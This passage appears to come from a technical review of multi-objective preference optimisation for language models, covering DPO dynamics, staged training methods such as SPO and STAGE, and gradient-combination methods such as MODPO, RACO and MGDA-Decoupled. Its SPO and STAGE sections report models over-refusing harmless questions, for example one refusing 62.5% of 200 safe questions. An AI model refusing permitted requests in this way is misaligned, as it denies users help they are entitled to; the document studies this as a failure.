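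$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx \eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx \eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big).$$

The chosen response loses probability if $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is longer. For example, if the gradients have lengths of 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.8, the chosen response's log-probability changes in proportion to 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. The rejected response's changes in proportion to 1.6 − 4 = −2.4, so the margin still grows.

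Both gradients depend on the model's current probabilities. In the earlier one-word example, a full DPO step lowers the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by 4, 9 and 0. "No" gains probability only if its score falls by less than the average fall, weighted by the current probabilities. With "No" at 85% and "Never" at 5%, the average fall is 3.85, so "No" loses probability from the start. If the model starts with "No" at 40%, "Never" at 50% and "Yes" at 10%, the average fall is 6.1, so "No" gains probability at first. The table follows the second case.

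| Total movement, in full steps | "No" (chosen) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 46.9% | 35.6% | 17.5% |
| 0.2 | 49.6% | 22.8% | 27.6% |
| 0.3 | 47.4% | 13.2% | 39.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.9% | 3.5% | 62.6% |

DPO raises the chosen word's probability while the rejected word is still likely and lowers it once the rejected word is unlikely. Jian and colleagues observed the same pattern with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, where the probability of the chosen responses rose slowly and then fell, while that of the rejected responses fell throughout.

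They also claim that the chosen response's probability always rises relative to the rejected one's. This holds for log-probabilities but not for probabilities. Between the last two rows of the table, "No" loses 13.5 percentage points and "Never" loses only 9.7.

The lost probability can go to an answer that is not in the training pairs. Jian and colleagues sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" and trained on five correct and five incorrect ones, leaving out the model's most probable answer. DPO made the correct answers more probable and the incorrect ones less probable, but it also raised the probability of the omitted answer. If a model's most probable answer after SFT is wrong and never appears in the pairs, DPO can therefore make it more probable still.

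### Supervised fine-tuning as a first stage

DPO can lower accuracy even when SFT comes first. On GSM8K, Jian and colleagues found that SFT raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B from 36.3% to 44.3%, and that DPO then lowered it to 35.4%, slightly below its accuracy before SFT. For Llama-3.2-1B, SFT raised accuracy from 5.1% to 50.5%, and DPO lowered it to 49.6%.

Their remedy continues SFT during DPO. The SFT loss mainly determines the original network's weights, while the DPO loss also trains an added LoRA adapter. One penalty keeps the SFT loss near its best value, and another applies when the rejected response's gradient is longer than the chosen one's. The two models reached 49.3% and 54.4%. Like the alternating experiments, these results support continued SFT, but they compare training methods rather than starting points. Running the same DPO stage from several SFT checkpoints would directly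 test sensitivity to initialisation.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues, in *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models* (2026), come closer to isolating the first stage. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model that describes images, using a two-stage method called Cooling-Weighted DPO. The first stage, which uses 75% of the data, is a constrained form of SFT that trains the model to reproduce good captions while limiting how training affects slightly wrong ones. The resulting model is the reference for the second stage, which is DPO with a weight that shrinks the rejected caption's influence when the model already assigns it a low probability.

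The ablation changes one stage at a time. CIDEr measures agreement with human-written captions, and MMMU is a test of questions about images.

| First stage | Second stage | CIDEr | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained SFT | Cooling-Weighted DPO | 142.6 | 74.6 |
| Ordinary SFT | Cooling-Weighted DPO | 138.9 | 72.8 |
| None | Cooling-Weighted DPO | 137.6 | 71.8 |
| Constrained SFT | None | 140.7 | 72.9 |

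Skipping the first stage lowers the CIDEr score by 5.0 points, but that run also used only a quarter of the data if the data splits stayed the same, as the paper indicates. Replacing constrained SFT with ordinary SFT is the fairer comparison, and it lowers the score by 3.7 points. The kind of SFT therefore seems to matter more than whether SFT is used at all. The first stage alone also scores higher than the second alone.

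It is less clear why the constraint helps. Zhang and colleagues say that it stops the model from making the wrong captions too improbable, which would fit Ren and Sutherland's finding that DPO does less damage when rejected responses are still probable. The published formula instead adds a penalty when the wrong captions are too probable and none when they are too improbable. The ablation supports the stage as implemented, but a developer copying it would need to know which version the experiments used. The ablation also doesn't directly test conflicting objectives, because the pairs rank captions by accuracy alone.

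### Protecting the objectives trained first

When a warm-up stage trains one preference objective before another, the obvious danger is the partial forgetting that *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* measured in ordinary sequential DPO. Lou, Zhang and colleagues, in *Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025), add a constraint against it. (Jian and colleagues abbreviate their own method to SPO too; here the abbreviation means only Lou and colleagues' method.)

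SPO trains on one objective per stage. Stage $n$ maximises the new reward $R_n$, subject to two kinds of limit:

$$\max_{\pi_n}\ \mathbb{E}[R_n] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_{n-1})\le H_0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R_i]\ge H_i \ \text{ for every earlier } i.$$

The first limit keeps the policy near the previous stage's model, and the second sets a minimum for the average reward on each earlier objective. With two objectives, the solution has the form

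$$\pi_2^*\;\propto\;\pi_1\,e^{(\alpha R_1+R_2)/\beta},$$

where α controls how strongly the second stage protects the first objective. The first-stage model supplies $R_1$ as an implicit reward, and the same substitution that produces DPO gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\varphi_2-\alpha\beta\,\varphi_1\big).$$

Both $\varphi$ terms use pairs labelled for the second objective. $\varphi_2$ is the new policy's margin relative to the first-stage model, and $\varphi_1$ is the first-stage model's margin relative to the original model. A pair gets a larger weight in the gradient if the first stage already favoured the chosen response, which makes $\varphi_1$ positive, and a smaller weight if the two objectives disagree, which makes $\varphi_1$ negative.

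The loss equals ordinary DPO with $\pi_1(\pi_1/\pi_0)^\alpha$ as the reference model, where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_1$ is the model after the first stage. This reference exaggerates the change made by the first stage. If every stage reaches its optimum, the final policy maximises $(1+\alpha)R_1+R_2$, while plain sequential DPO with a renewed reference maximises $R_1+R_2$.

A small α can matter because β amplifies it. In the earlier locked-car calculation, α was 0, and training on helpfulness and then on safety with a renewed reference gave an even split. At α = 0.1, the model explains 80% of the time, and at α = 0.3, 98% of the time. With three objectives, the final weights are $1+2\alpha$, $1+\alpha$ and 1. The order of the stages therefore also sets the weights, and a developer who wants equal weights would need to compensate.

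Lou and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on PKU-SafeRLHF. In a modified version of the dataset, they added harmless but unhelpful refusals to sharpen the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. They used GPT-4 to compare SPO's responses with those of a model trained through the same sequence of stages at α = 0. Each table cell gives win rates on two sets of test questions.

| Model and data | Trained first | SPO's win rates, helpfulness | SPO's win rates, harmlessness |
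|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, modified | Helpfulness | 81.5%, 78.0% | 41.9%, 40.5% |
| 13B, modified | Helpfulness | 81.5%, 81.5% | 57.5%, 54.3% |
| 7B, original | Harmlessness | 53.1%, 56.3% | 76.9%, 76.2% |

SPO's large lead is always on the objective trained first, which is what the constraint should produce. The 13-billion-parameter model also did better on harmlessness, the second objective. Lou and colleagues explain that the unprotected model overfitted and gave extremely simple, harmless answers.

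A separate test used 200 safe questions. The unprotected 7-billion-parameter model refused 62.5% of them after one epoch of harmlessness training, 30.5% after the second, and 46.0% by the fifth. SPO's rate was zero at every check. The unprotected model's refusal rate reversed direction only once, and harmlessness was the only objective in training at the time, so this isn't evidence of oscillation between two preferences.

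The effect of α is steeper than the theory suggests. Raising it from 0 to 0.05 lifted the average helpfulness reward from 1.42 to 6.53, while raising it from 0.05 to 0.7 added only 0.60. The harmlessness reward fell much more evenly, from 2.29 to 1.30 and then to −1.42. Most of the helpfulness gain may come early because a little protection is enough to stop the model from refusing by default, which leaves little room for further improvement.

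An artificial test used four objectives, each rewarding responses that contained a particular marker. One response could contain all four markers, so the preferences were compatible. After four stages of plain sequential training, the model produced the last marker in 99.7% of responses, the first in 10.7% and the other two almost never. With SPO, it produced the four markers in 98.0%, 77.7%, 64.7% and 83.3% of responses, and all of them together in 50.3%. Plain sequential training can therefore lose earlier preferences even when they don't conflict with later ones.

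These comparisons are good evidence that a sequence with protection retains more than one without it, but weaker evidence that a sequence is better than joint training. SPO beat DPO on a mixed dataset, but that dataset always put harmlessness first and assigned labels at random when both responses were harmless, which discarded much of the helpfulness data. A weighted sum of the two DPO losses would have been a stronger baseline.

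### Choosing a method before improving it

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* separates strategy from execution because a single label can't determine whether a careless solution with a good strategy should rank above a careful solution with a poor one.

The base model solved each of 450 mathematics problems eight times, using a different strategy each time, such as working backwards or checking each step. A language model scored the solutions from 0 to 1. The first phase uses 3,150 pairs, each consisting of the best solution to a problem and one of the other seven. The second phase uses 2,680 pairs, most of which consist of an original solution and the model's corrected version of it using the same strategy.

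DeepSeek-R1 (8B) picked the best strategy for 44% of problems before training and 76% after the first phase. Its accuracy on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, rose from 64.2% to 66.1% after the first phase and 69.8% after the second. With 150 test problems, that is about three more correct answers after the first phase and another six after the second. These gains suggest that both kinds of pairs help, but they don't establish that the phases have to be separate or in this order. Testing that would require comparisons with training on all the pairs together and with the phases reversed.

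### Admitting objectives one at a time

SPO replaces one objective with the next. *STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the earlier objectives in training and adds new ones one at a time. STAGE uses PPO, so its results are evidence about staging in general, not about DPO. A language model scores every response on 15 qualities, including accuracy, creativity and ethical compliance, and PPO maximises a weighted average of the scores for the active objectives.

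STAGE chooses the order by training on all 15 objectives for 50 steps. For each objective $i$, it records the relative gain $g_i$ in average score and the standard deviation $s_i$ of the scores. It rescales both to run from 0 to 1 across the objectives and computes

$$d_i=\tfrac12\,(1-\hat g_i)+\tfrac12\,\hat s_i.$$

Objectives whose scores improve little and fluctuate count as hard and enter first. Creativity, reasoning quality and numerical sensitivity were in the hardest group, and helpfulness and ethical compliance were in the easiest. The difficulty rating partly reflects room for improvement. An objective that starts at 0.95 can gain at most about 5%, so it may look hard because the model already does it well.

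STAGE uses two gates to determine when to add the next objective. Within each stage, it tracks how far each active objective's latest average score is below its best average so far. The instantaneous gate requires this gap to be small for every active objective. The windowed gate also requires the sum of the gaps over recent batches to be small. If the gates stay closed for 100 steps, a patience limit adds the next objective anyway. Training lasted 600 steps and added 14 objectives to the first, so the patience limit could have triggered at most five of the additions.

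The gates detect recent falls in a score rather than successful learning, so a score that has never improved passes, as does one that is steadily rising. As published, the rule would open both gates after the first batch of every stage, because that batch sets the best score and the gap is zero. The program presumably requires a minimum number of batches.

Within a stage, an objective with score $r$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{1-r}$. If a response scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for creativity, creativity gets 65% of the weight.

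Tong and colleagues tested the final models on 16 benchmark columns, using GPT-5-chat as the judge.

| Method | Average, Qwen3-0.6B | Average, Llama3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.78 | 52.38 |
| PPO with one overall score | 39.32 | 57.59 |
| STAGE | 44.81 | 62.93 |

STAGE beats the strongest baseline, PPO with one overall score, by 5.49 and 5.34 points on the two models. Most of the lead comes from two columns based on OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal. One covers toxic requests and the other covers harmless requests that look dangerous. Without them, STAGE averages 40.29 on Qwen against 40.67 for plain PPO, and 60.57 on Llama against 59.44. The two columns capture the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, so the gain is relevant, but it isn't a general improvement.

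The ablation on Qwen suggests that the weighting is responsible for much of it.

| Components | Published average | Average of the 16 published scores |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 32.78 | 32.78 |
| Adaptive weighting | 38.13 | 41.25 |
| Weighting and instantaneous gate | 41.66 | 41.66 |
| Weighting and windowed gate | 41.63 | 41.63 |
| Weighting and both gates | 42.22 | 42.22 |
| All of these and the hard-to-easy order | 44.81 | 44.81 |

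The published average for adaptive weighting doesn't match the individual scores in its row. If those scores are correct, weighting adds 8.5 points, the two gates together add 1.0 and the order adds 2.6. Weighting alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement over plain PPO on toxic requests and about four-fifths of it on harmless ones. Tong and colleagues list adaptive weighting with every objective active from the start as a control for future work, so even the weighting-only row may not be a reliable comparison with unstaged training.

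Longer patience limits improved the average score, which was 42.47 at 15 steps, 44.50 at 30 and 45.23 at 100. Qwen3-235B produced these scores and also supplied the training rewards. The two judges rank the methods similarly, but Tong and colleagues used no human judges and ran each configuration once.

A DPO version would need different gates. Margins on consistent pairs keep growing, so they would nearly always be at their best value, and a gate based on them would stay open. Preference accuracy on held-out pairs and the log-probabilities of the chosen responses would be more informative. Keeping the earlier objectives active should work well with DPO, because a pair's weight in the gradient rises again if later training shrinks its margin.

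### Hard objectives first or last

STAGE starts with the hardest objectives. Tong and colleagues describe SPO as going from easy to hard, but Lou and colleagues chose its order for each dataset. They trained on harmlessness first with the original data and on helpfulness first with the modified data, to prevent overfitting to refusals. Tong and colleagues describe Curri-DPO as also going from easy to hard, but ordering response pairs instead of objectives, starting with the pairs that differ most in quality.

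Among these experiments, only STAGE's adapted version of SPO was trained with the order of objectives reversed. Easy-to-hard training averaged 6.63 on Qwen and 23.05 on Llama, compared with 5.23 and 14.83 for hard-to-easy training, all far below the untrained models. Several of the Qwen scores are about 5% on two-way classification tests where guessing would give 50%, so the models had probably stopped producing usable answers. The adaptation also split the data by source instead of by objective and replaced SPO's loss with a KL penalty. The results are therefore weak evidence about both SPO and the effect of order. STAGE's own order was never reversed, although swapping a few objectives of middling difficulty made little difference.

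The two recommendations may be less contradictory than they look. In a plain sequence, the last objective is the least likely to be forgotten, which is a reason to put the hardest one last. But if earlier objectives stay active, starting with the hardest gives it the most training. If all 15 of STAGE's stages were equally long and all active objectives had equal weight, the first objective would supply 22% of the total reward signal and the last 0.4%. SPO also gives earlier objectives more weight, which would favour the same order. An experiment on order would need to hold each objective's total weight constant, or it would mostly measure how much training each one received.

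## Reconciling several preferences in one update

Training on every objective from the start removes the need to choose an order, but each step then has to combine several gradients into one update to the model. The simplest rule is to follow the gradient of a weighted sum of DPO losses, but the resulting step can make one objective worse even when another step would improve them all. Multi-Objective DPO (2023) changes the loss, while RACO and MGDA-Decoupled (both 2026) change how each step combines the gradients.

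### How a large gradient overrides a small one

The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, so an objective's influence on the step depends on its gradient's length as well as its weight. In DPO, that length depends on how well the policy already ranks the responses in each pair, how sensitive the log-probabilities are to the parameters, and how closely the gradients from different pairs in a batch align.

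Suppose a model has two parameters. The direction (4, 0) lowers the helpfulness loss fastest, and (−1, 1) lowers the harmlessness loss fastest. The dot product of a small step with either direction gives the step's improvement on that objective. With equal weights, the step is the average, (1.5, 0.5). It improves helpfulness by 4 × 1.5 = 6 but changes harmlessness by −1.5 + 0.5 = −1, so harmlessness gets worse.

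With a weight of λ on helpfulness, the step is (5λ − 1, 1 − λ). It is shortest at λ = 3/13, where it is about (0.15, 0.77) and improves both objectives by 0.62. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, follows the shortest weighted average of the gradients at every step. For a given step length, this direction gives the largest improvement to the objective that improves least.

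The shortest average is still a weighted sum, and any λ between 20% and 33% would improve both objectives here. A developer could fix this step by choosing better weights, but the suitable weights change during training because the gradients change.

DPO partly limits the problem. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ in the gradient falls towards zero for pairs the policy has learned, so a dominant objective eventually loses influence. But for neglected pairs the factor can only rise from 0.5 to 1, which at most doubles their weight.

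### Multi-Objective DPO

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, introduces Multi-Objective DPO (MODPO), which combines rewards instead of losses. To balance helpfulness and safety, a developer first trains an ordinary reward model on the safety pairs. The developer then trains the policy only on the helpfulness pairs, with a loss that accounts for the safety rewards.

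The derivation follows DPO's. The best policy for the weighted reward $w_h r_h+w_s r_s$ satisfies

$$w_h r_h+w_s r_s=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Solving for $r_h$ and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry model removes $Z(x)$, as before. With $m$ for the margin on a helpfulness pair, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{w_h}\Big[\beta m-w_s\big(r_s(x,y_w)-r_s(x,y_l)\big)\Big]\right).$$

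The safety term changes the margin that minimises the loss. Suppose 80% of helpfulness labels favour explaining how to open the locked car, 80% of safety labels favour refusing, and the weights are equal. The safety model's reward is then 1.39 higher for refusing than for explaining. At a margin of zero, the loss predicts that $\sigma(1.39)$, or 80%, of helpfulness labellers will choose the explanation. This matches the labels, so the policy does not change. Ordinary DPO on the same helpfulness pairs would raise the margin to 13.9 at β = 0.1. The SPO method of Lou and colleagues uses a similar term but takes the other objective's reward from an earlier policy.

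Zhou and colleagues claim that MODPO has the same optimal policy as reinforcement learning on the weighted rewards. They prove that the new form of the loss can still represent every possible preference reward. The equivalence concerns the optimum, as DPO's equivalence with RLHF does, but it also requires an accurate reward model for the other objective. The loss multiplies that model's errors by $w_s/w_h$, which is 9 when helpfulness has a weight of 0.1.

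A weighted sum of rewards can favour a different response from a weighted sum of DPO losses. Suppose a model can either explain or refuse. Helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and 70% of its labels favour explaining, while safety has a weight of 0.3 and 90% of its labels favour refusing. With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the best policy explains 69% of the time under the weighted losses and 34% of the time under the weighted rewards. Safety has more influence under the weighted rewards because they depend on the log-odds of the labels, which grow faster than percentages as the labels near unanimity.

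The main safety experiment used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, with two existing reward models in place of labellers. MODPO gave better trade-offs than the weighted sum of losses, and trade-offs at least as good as those from reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the weighted sum may have done worse because it learned from two noisy sets of preferences at once. However, they compared distance from the reference model only for MODPO and reinforcement learning, so MODPO may have outperformed the weighted sum partly by moving further from that model.

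Training one language model for safety took 4.0 GPU-hours with MODPO and 13.8 with reinforcement learning. Training one to answer long questions took 9.4 and 34.0 GPU-hours respectively. These savings were a strong argument for MODPO in 2023, when the obvious alternative was to run reinforcement learning for each choice of weights. They don't show that MODPO is better than current methods that need no reward model. All the experiments used automatic judges, and none had more than three objectives.

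### RACO and conflict-averse steps

Chen and colleagues presented Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives (RACO) at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. RACO trains directly on each objective's preference pairs. Chen and colleagues argue that plain MGDA may settle on a compromise unrelated to the weights a developer chose, so RACO adapts conflict-averse gradient descent, which starts from the weighted gradient step and corrects it.

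Let $v_i$ be the direction that lowers objective $i$'s loss fastest and $v_0=\sum_i w_i v_i$ the ordinary weighted step. The corrected step solves

$$\max_d\;\min_i\; v_i\cdot d\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \lVert d-v_0\rVert\le c\,\lVert v_0\rVert .$$

The algorithm finds the step that most helps the worst-off objective within a distance $c\lVert v_0\rVert$ of the weighted step $v_0$, where $c$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The solution adds to $v_0$ a vector of length $c\lVert v_0\rVert$ in the direction of a mixture $\sum_i p_i v_i$. The algorithm calculates the correction weights $p_i$ from the gradients.

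In the two-parameter example, with equal weights, the steps compare as follows.

| Rule | Step | Change in helpfulness | Change in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (1.50, 0.50) | +6.0 | −1.0 |
| Shortest weighted average | (0.15, 0.77) | +0.62 | +0.62 |
| Conflict-averse, $c$ = 0.4 | (1.05, 0.95) | +4.2 | −0.11 |
| Conflict-averse, $c$ = 0.7 | (0.72, 1.28) | +2.9 | +0.57 |

Conflict aversion therefore doesn't guarantee that every objective improves. Harmlessness still gets slightly worse at $c$ = 0.4, the value Chen and colleagues used for the Llama model and the instruction-tuned Qwen model.

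The correction can also go too far towards an objective with little weight. RACO includes a clipping step that is meant to prevent this and protect the developer's weights. It replaces each correction weight $p_i$ with the smaller of $p_i$ and the developer's weight $w_i$. But the algorithm then rescales the clipped mixture to the full length $c\lVert v_0\rVert$, so clipping has no effect if the whole correction goes to one objective. This happens in every conflict-averse row of the table, and also when helpfulness has a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2.

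When both correction weights are positive, clipping turns the step back towards the weighted sum. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts on which two objectives have opposite labels. The first objective has a weight of only 0.05.

| Steps and rule | Loss 1 (weight 0.05) | Loss 2 (weight 0.95) | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 1, weighted sum | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
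| 1, conflict-averse | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 1, clipped | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 100, weighted sum | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 100, conflict-averse | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 100, clipped | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Only the unclipped correction lowers both losses in the first step. The clipped correction raises the first loss even more than the plain weighted sum. It points almost exactly along the weighted step (a cosine of 0.98), so most of its quick progress comes from taking a longer step, which a higher learning rate would also do. After 100 steps, the plain weighted sum has the lowest weighted loss of the three.

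Chen and colleagues prove that, with two objectives, clipping speeds up progress on the weighted loss compared with the unclipped method. It doesn't follow that clipping beats ordinary training on the weighted sum.

### What RACO's convergence theorem guarantees

A model is Pareto-critical if, to a first approximation, no small step lowers every loss at once. Equivalently, some weighted average of the losses' gradients is zero. Every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto-critical, but the reverse is not always true.

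The theorem assumes that each loss's gradient changes at a bounded rate and that the learning rate η is small enough. For any $c$ below 1, every limit point of training is then Pareto-critical and a critical point of the weighted loss $\mathcal{L}_w$. Within $T$ steps, the smallest squared gradient of the weighted loss is at most

$$\frac{2\,\mathcal{L}_w(\theta_0)}{\eta\,(1-c^2)\,T}.$$

The bound is tightest at $c=0$, which is ordinary gradient descent on the weighted sum, and is 2.8 times as large at $c=0.8$. The theorem therefore shows that the correction does no lasting harm, but not that it helps. RACO's limit points are also critical points of the weighted-sum loss, so any advantage must come from the path training takes, where it stops, or which critical point it reaches.

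The proof covers gradients calculated on the full dataset, while the experiments used small batches. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that a proof for small batches would also have to account for how noise affects clipping. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a limit point exists, and DPO's margins can grow without bound when labels are unanimous.

### RACO on summaries and safety

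The summarisation experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five weight settings between 0.2 and 0.8. Chen and colleagues compared RACO with the plain weighted sum and with AMoPO, which adjusts the balance between objectives during training. With unequal weights, AMoPO, like the weighted sum, tended to sacrifice the objective with the lower weight, while RACO improved both quality and conciseness. On Llama, with a weight of 0.8 on quality, only RACO improved conciseness.

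For each objective, their measure applies σ to the log-probability of the preferred summary minus that of the other, then averages over held-out pairs. On a pair with opposite labels, the values for quality and conciseness always add up to 1, so one can rise only if the other falls. Both averages can rise together only if the model improves on pairs where the better summary is also the shorter one, about 40% of the dataset. RACO's improvement on both objectives is thus evidence that it learned these shared preferences without losing too much on the rest.

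In a second test, the two objectives were quality and faithfulness to the original post. RACO again gave the best trade-offs on 2,000 posts, especially with very unequal weights, but the scores came from two judge models. To test safety, Chen and colleagues trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B on BeaverTails. They asked GPT-5.1 to compare RACO's responses with those of each alternative method and to prioritise harmlessness.

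RACO won 51–79% of these comparisons on the instruction-tuned Qwen model and also led on the base Gemma, but it won 43–64% on the base Qwen and 46–64% on the instruction-tuned Gemma. Nearly all the win rates are multiples of 1/166, which suggests 83 or 166 comparisons per win rate and a sampling error of four to six percentage points. Several of the smaller leads and losses could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to RACO giving up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness, a trade this judge would not reward.

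They also chose $c$ separately for different models, using 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 0.7 for the instruction-tuned Gemma and 0.8 for the base models. On Qwen's summaries, values from 0.35 to 0.45 gave similar results. In the ablation, clipping helped most with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, where the unclipped correction gave a large weight to the less important objective. This supports clipping as a practical adjustment, although it has no effect in some cases.

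### MGDA-Decoupled

Plain MGDA gives the most weight to short gradients. If the policy has nearly learned one objective, that objective's gradient is close to zero, and the shortest weighted average consists almost entirely of it. Training then stalls even though the other objective is far from learned. One common remedy rescales every gradient to the same length, but this gives a nearly learned objective as much influence as one that has barely improved.

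Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, divide each gradient by its loss instead. Their method finds the coefficients $c_i$, which are non-negative and add up to 1, that minimise

$$\left\lVert\sum_i c_i\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_i}{\mathcal{L}_i}\right\rVert .$$

It then applies those coefficients to the original gradients and takes a step against $\sum_i c_i\nabla\mathcal{L}_i$. An objective with a large loss and a small gradient gets a large coefficient. The reasoning is that the loss divided by the gradient's length estimates the distance to the optimum if the lowest possible loss is near zero.

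To compare speeds, Vári-Kakas and colleagues built a two-parameter problem in which both objectives have the same optimum but one loss is much steeper than the other. MGDA-Decoupled reached the optimum in 265 steps, compared with 319 for equal-length gradients and 1,201 for equal weights. Plain MGDA stalled. Because the objectives share an optimum, the problem tests how fast a method handles a difference in scale, not what compromise it finds.

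Calculating the coefficients from one set of gradients and applying them to another means the step is no longer guaranteed to improve every objective. In the earlier example, suppose the helpfulness loss is 0.4 and the harmlessness loss is 0.6. The coefficients are then 0.16 and 0.84, and the step is (−0.2, 0.84). This step improves harmlessness by 1.04 but worsens helpfulness by 0.8, even though a step of (0.15, 0.77) would improve both. When gradients conflict strongly, the method favours the objective with the larger loss. That may be fairer to a neglected objective, but it isn't the shared improvement that the paper describes.

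The loss is also an imperfect measure of progress. If labellers split 60 to 40 on every pair, the lowest possible DPO loss is 0.673, barely below the starting value of 0.693. An objective with such labels would seem barely trained even at its optimum, so the method would keep prioritising it.

The optimiser can also undo the calculation. Vári-Kakas and colleagues pass the combined gradient to Adam, which rescales each parameter's change. Adam's first step moves every parameter by about the same amount, so it would turn the direction (0.15, 0.77) into (1, 1), which improves helpfulness and leaves harmlessness unchanged.

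### Win rates on UltraFeedback

The language-model experiments used UltraFeedback's four objectives, with about 49,000 prompts for training and 15,000 for testing. GPT-4o compared each model's responses with the highest-rated response in the dataset. The remaining comparisons in the table were ties. GroupDRO raises the weights of objectives with higher losses. The "summed scores" method adds the four ratings before it chooses the preferred response.

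| Method | Gemma-2-2b: wins, losses | Qwen2.5-0.5B: wins, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3%, 41.5% | 16.6%, 80.7% |
| Summed scores | 55.4%, 40.8% | 17.5%, 79.8% |
| Equal weights | 55.7%, 40.9% | 18.5%, 78.6% |
| GroupDRO | 55.9%, 40.6% | 18.2%, 79.1% |
| MGDA, equal-length gradients | 55.6%, 41.2% | 18.5%, 78.6% |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 56.3%, 40.3% | 18.8%, 78.2% |

MGDA-Decoupled has the best overall result on both models, but its net win rate (wins minus losses) is only 1.2 points higher than that of equal weights on Gemma and 0.7 points higher on Qwen. It also leads equal weights on each of the four objectives with both models, by 0.3 to 1.4 points, which Vári-Kakas and colleagues take as a sign that it gets closer to the best available trade-offs. However, their significance tests compare each method only with the starting model, and the sampling error on each net win rate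 is about 0.8 points if the judge saw every test prompt. Each method was also trained only once, which isn't enough to establish a difference this small.

The experiments don't isolate the effect of dividing by the loss either, because the language-model comparison leaves out plain MGDA. Every DPO loss starts at $\log 2$, so MGDA-Decoupled and plain MGDA take the same first step. With one pass through the data and a very low learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁷ in the main text, 10⁻⁷ in the appendix), the losses may have stayed close enough for the two methods to behave similarly. Vári-Kakas and colleagues also set β to 0.5 because training was unstable at lower values, so combining gradients this way didn't remove the need to tune β.

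### Computing costs

Both 2026 methods need a separate gradient for each objective, whereas a weighted sum needs only the total gradient. In 16-bit precision, one gradient for the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model takes 5.2 gigabytes, so keeping four in memory would take about 21 gigabytes. Training only an adapter would greatly reduce this.

Choosing the coefficients takes little compute by comparison. With two objectives, RACO only has to solve a quadratic equation whose coefficients come from the dot products of the gradients. MGDA-Decoupled needs the dot product of every pair of gradients, so this part of the computation grows with the square of the number of objectives. Vári-Kakas and colleagues found this computation negligible with four objectives. They used a single Nvidia B200 GPU, while Chen and colleagues ran all their experiments on eight H200s.

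### Do the gradients oppose one another?

With equal weights, the average step makes an objective worse only if the cosine between the gradients is below $-\lVert g_{\text{short}}\rVert/\lVert g_{\text{long}}\rVert$. The two-parameter example easily meets this condition, because the cosine is −0.71 and one gradient is 2.8 times as long as the other. The lowest average cosine in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* was −0.007. At that value, one gradient would have to be about 140 times as long as the other for the step to make an objective worse. If those measurements also described joint training, gradient conflict would rarely matter.

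However, the sequential study's results are a poor guide to RACO's experiments, because that study compared gradients from different pairs, while RACO calculates both objectives' losses on the same batch. Suppose each pair's gradient has the same length and is unrelated to the others. If 60% of the pairs have opposite labels, as in the summarisation data, the cosine between the two objectives' gradients at the start of training is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. With equally long gradients and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted step starts to harm the lower-weighted objective once the cosine falls below −0.25. A general preference for shorter summaries affects every pair, so it could push the cosine below that threshold. The decline that Chen and colleagues saw in the lower-weighted objective fits this explanation.

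MGDA-Decoupled is closer to the sequential setting because it draws a separate batch for each objective. UltraFeedback's objectives also agree on most pairs, and Vári-Kakas and colleagues acknowledge that real conflicts may be sparse in this data. If the gradients are nearly at right angles, every positive weighting improves all the objectives, so any benefit would come from changing how much weight each one gets rather than from preventing any objective from getting worse. For example, plain MGDA would give weights of 6% and 94% to perpendicular gradients of lengths 4 and 1.

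The opposition between gradients also changes during training. At a Pareto-critical point, some weighted average of the gradients is zero, so if there are two gradients and neither is zero, they must point in exactly opposite directions. Objectives that are compatible early in training can therefore conflict later, once the model has made the improvements they share. A cosine measured early, or after a single pass through the data, may not reveal this conflict.

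### Choices that no update can settle

At a Pareto-optimal point, improving one objective means worsening another. If the two objectives label the locked-car pair in opposite ways and the model has no other response to consider, the model is at such a point from the start. Because the two gradients are always opposed, MGDA can weight them so that they cancel, and the policy never changes. A starting model that refuses 90% of the time would keep refusing at that rate, so the result would depend on the starting model rather than on a decision by the developer.

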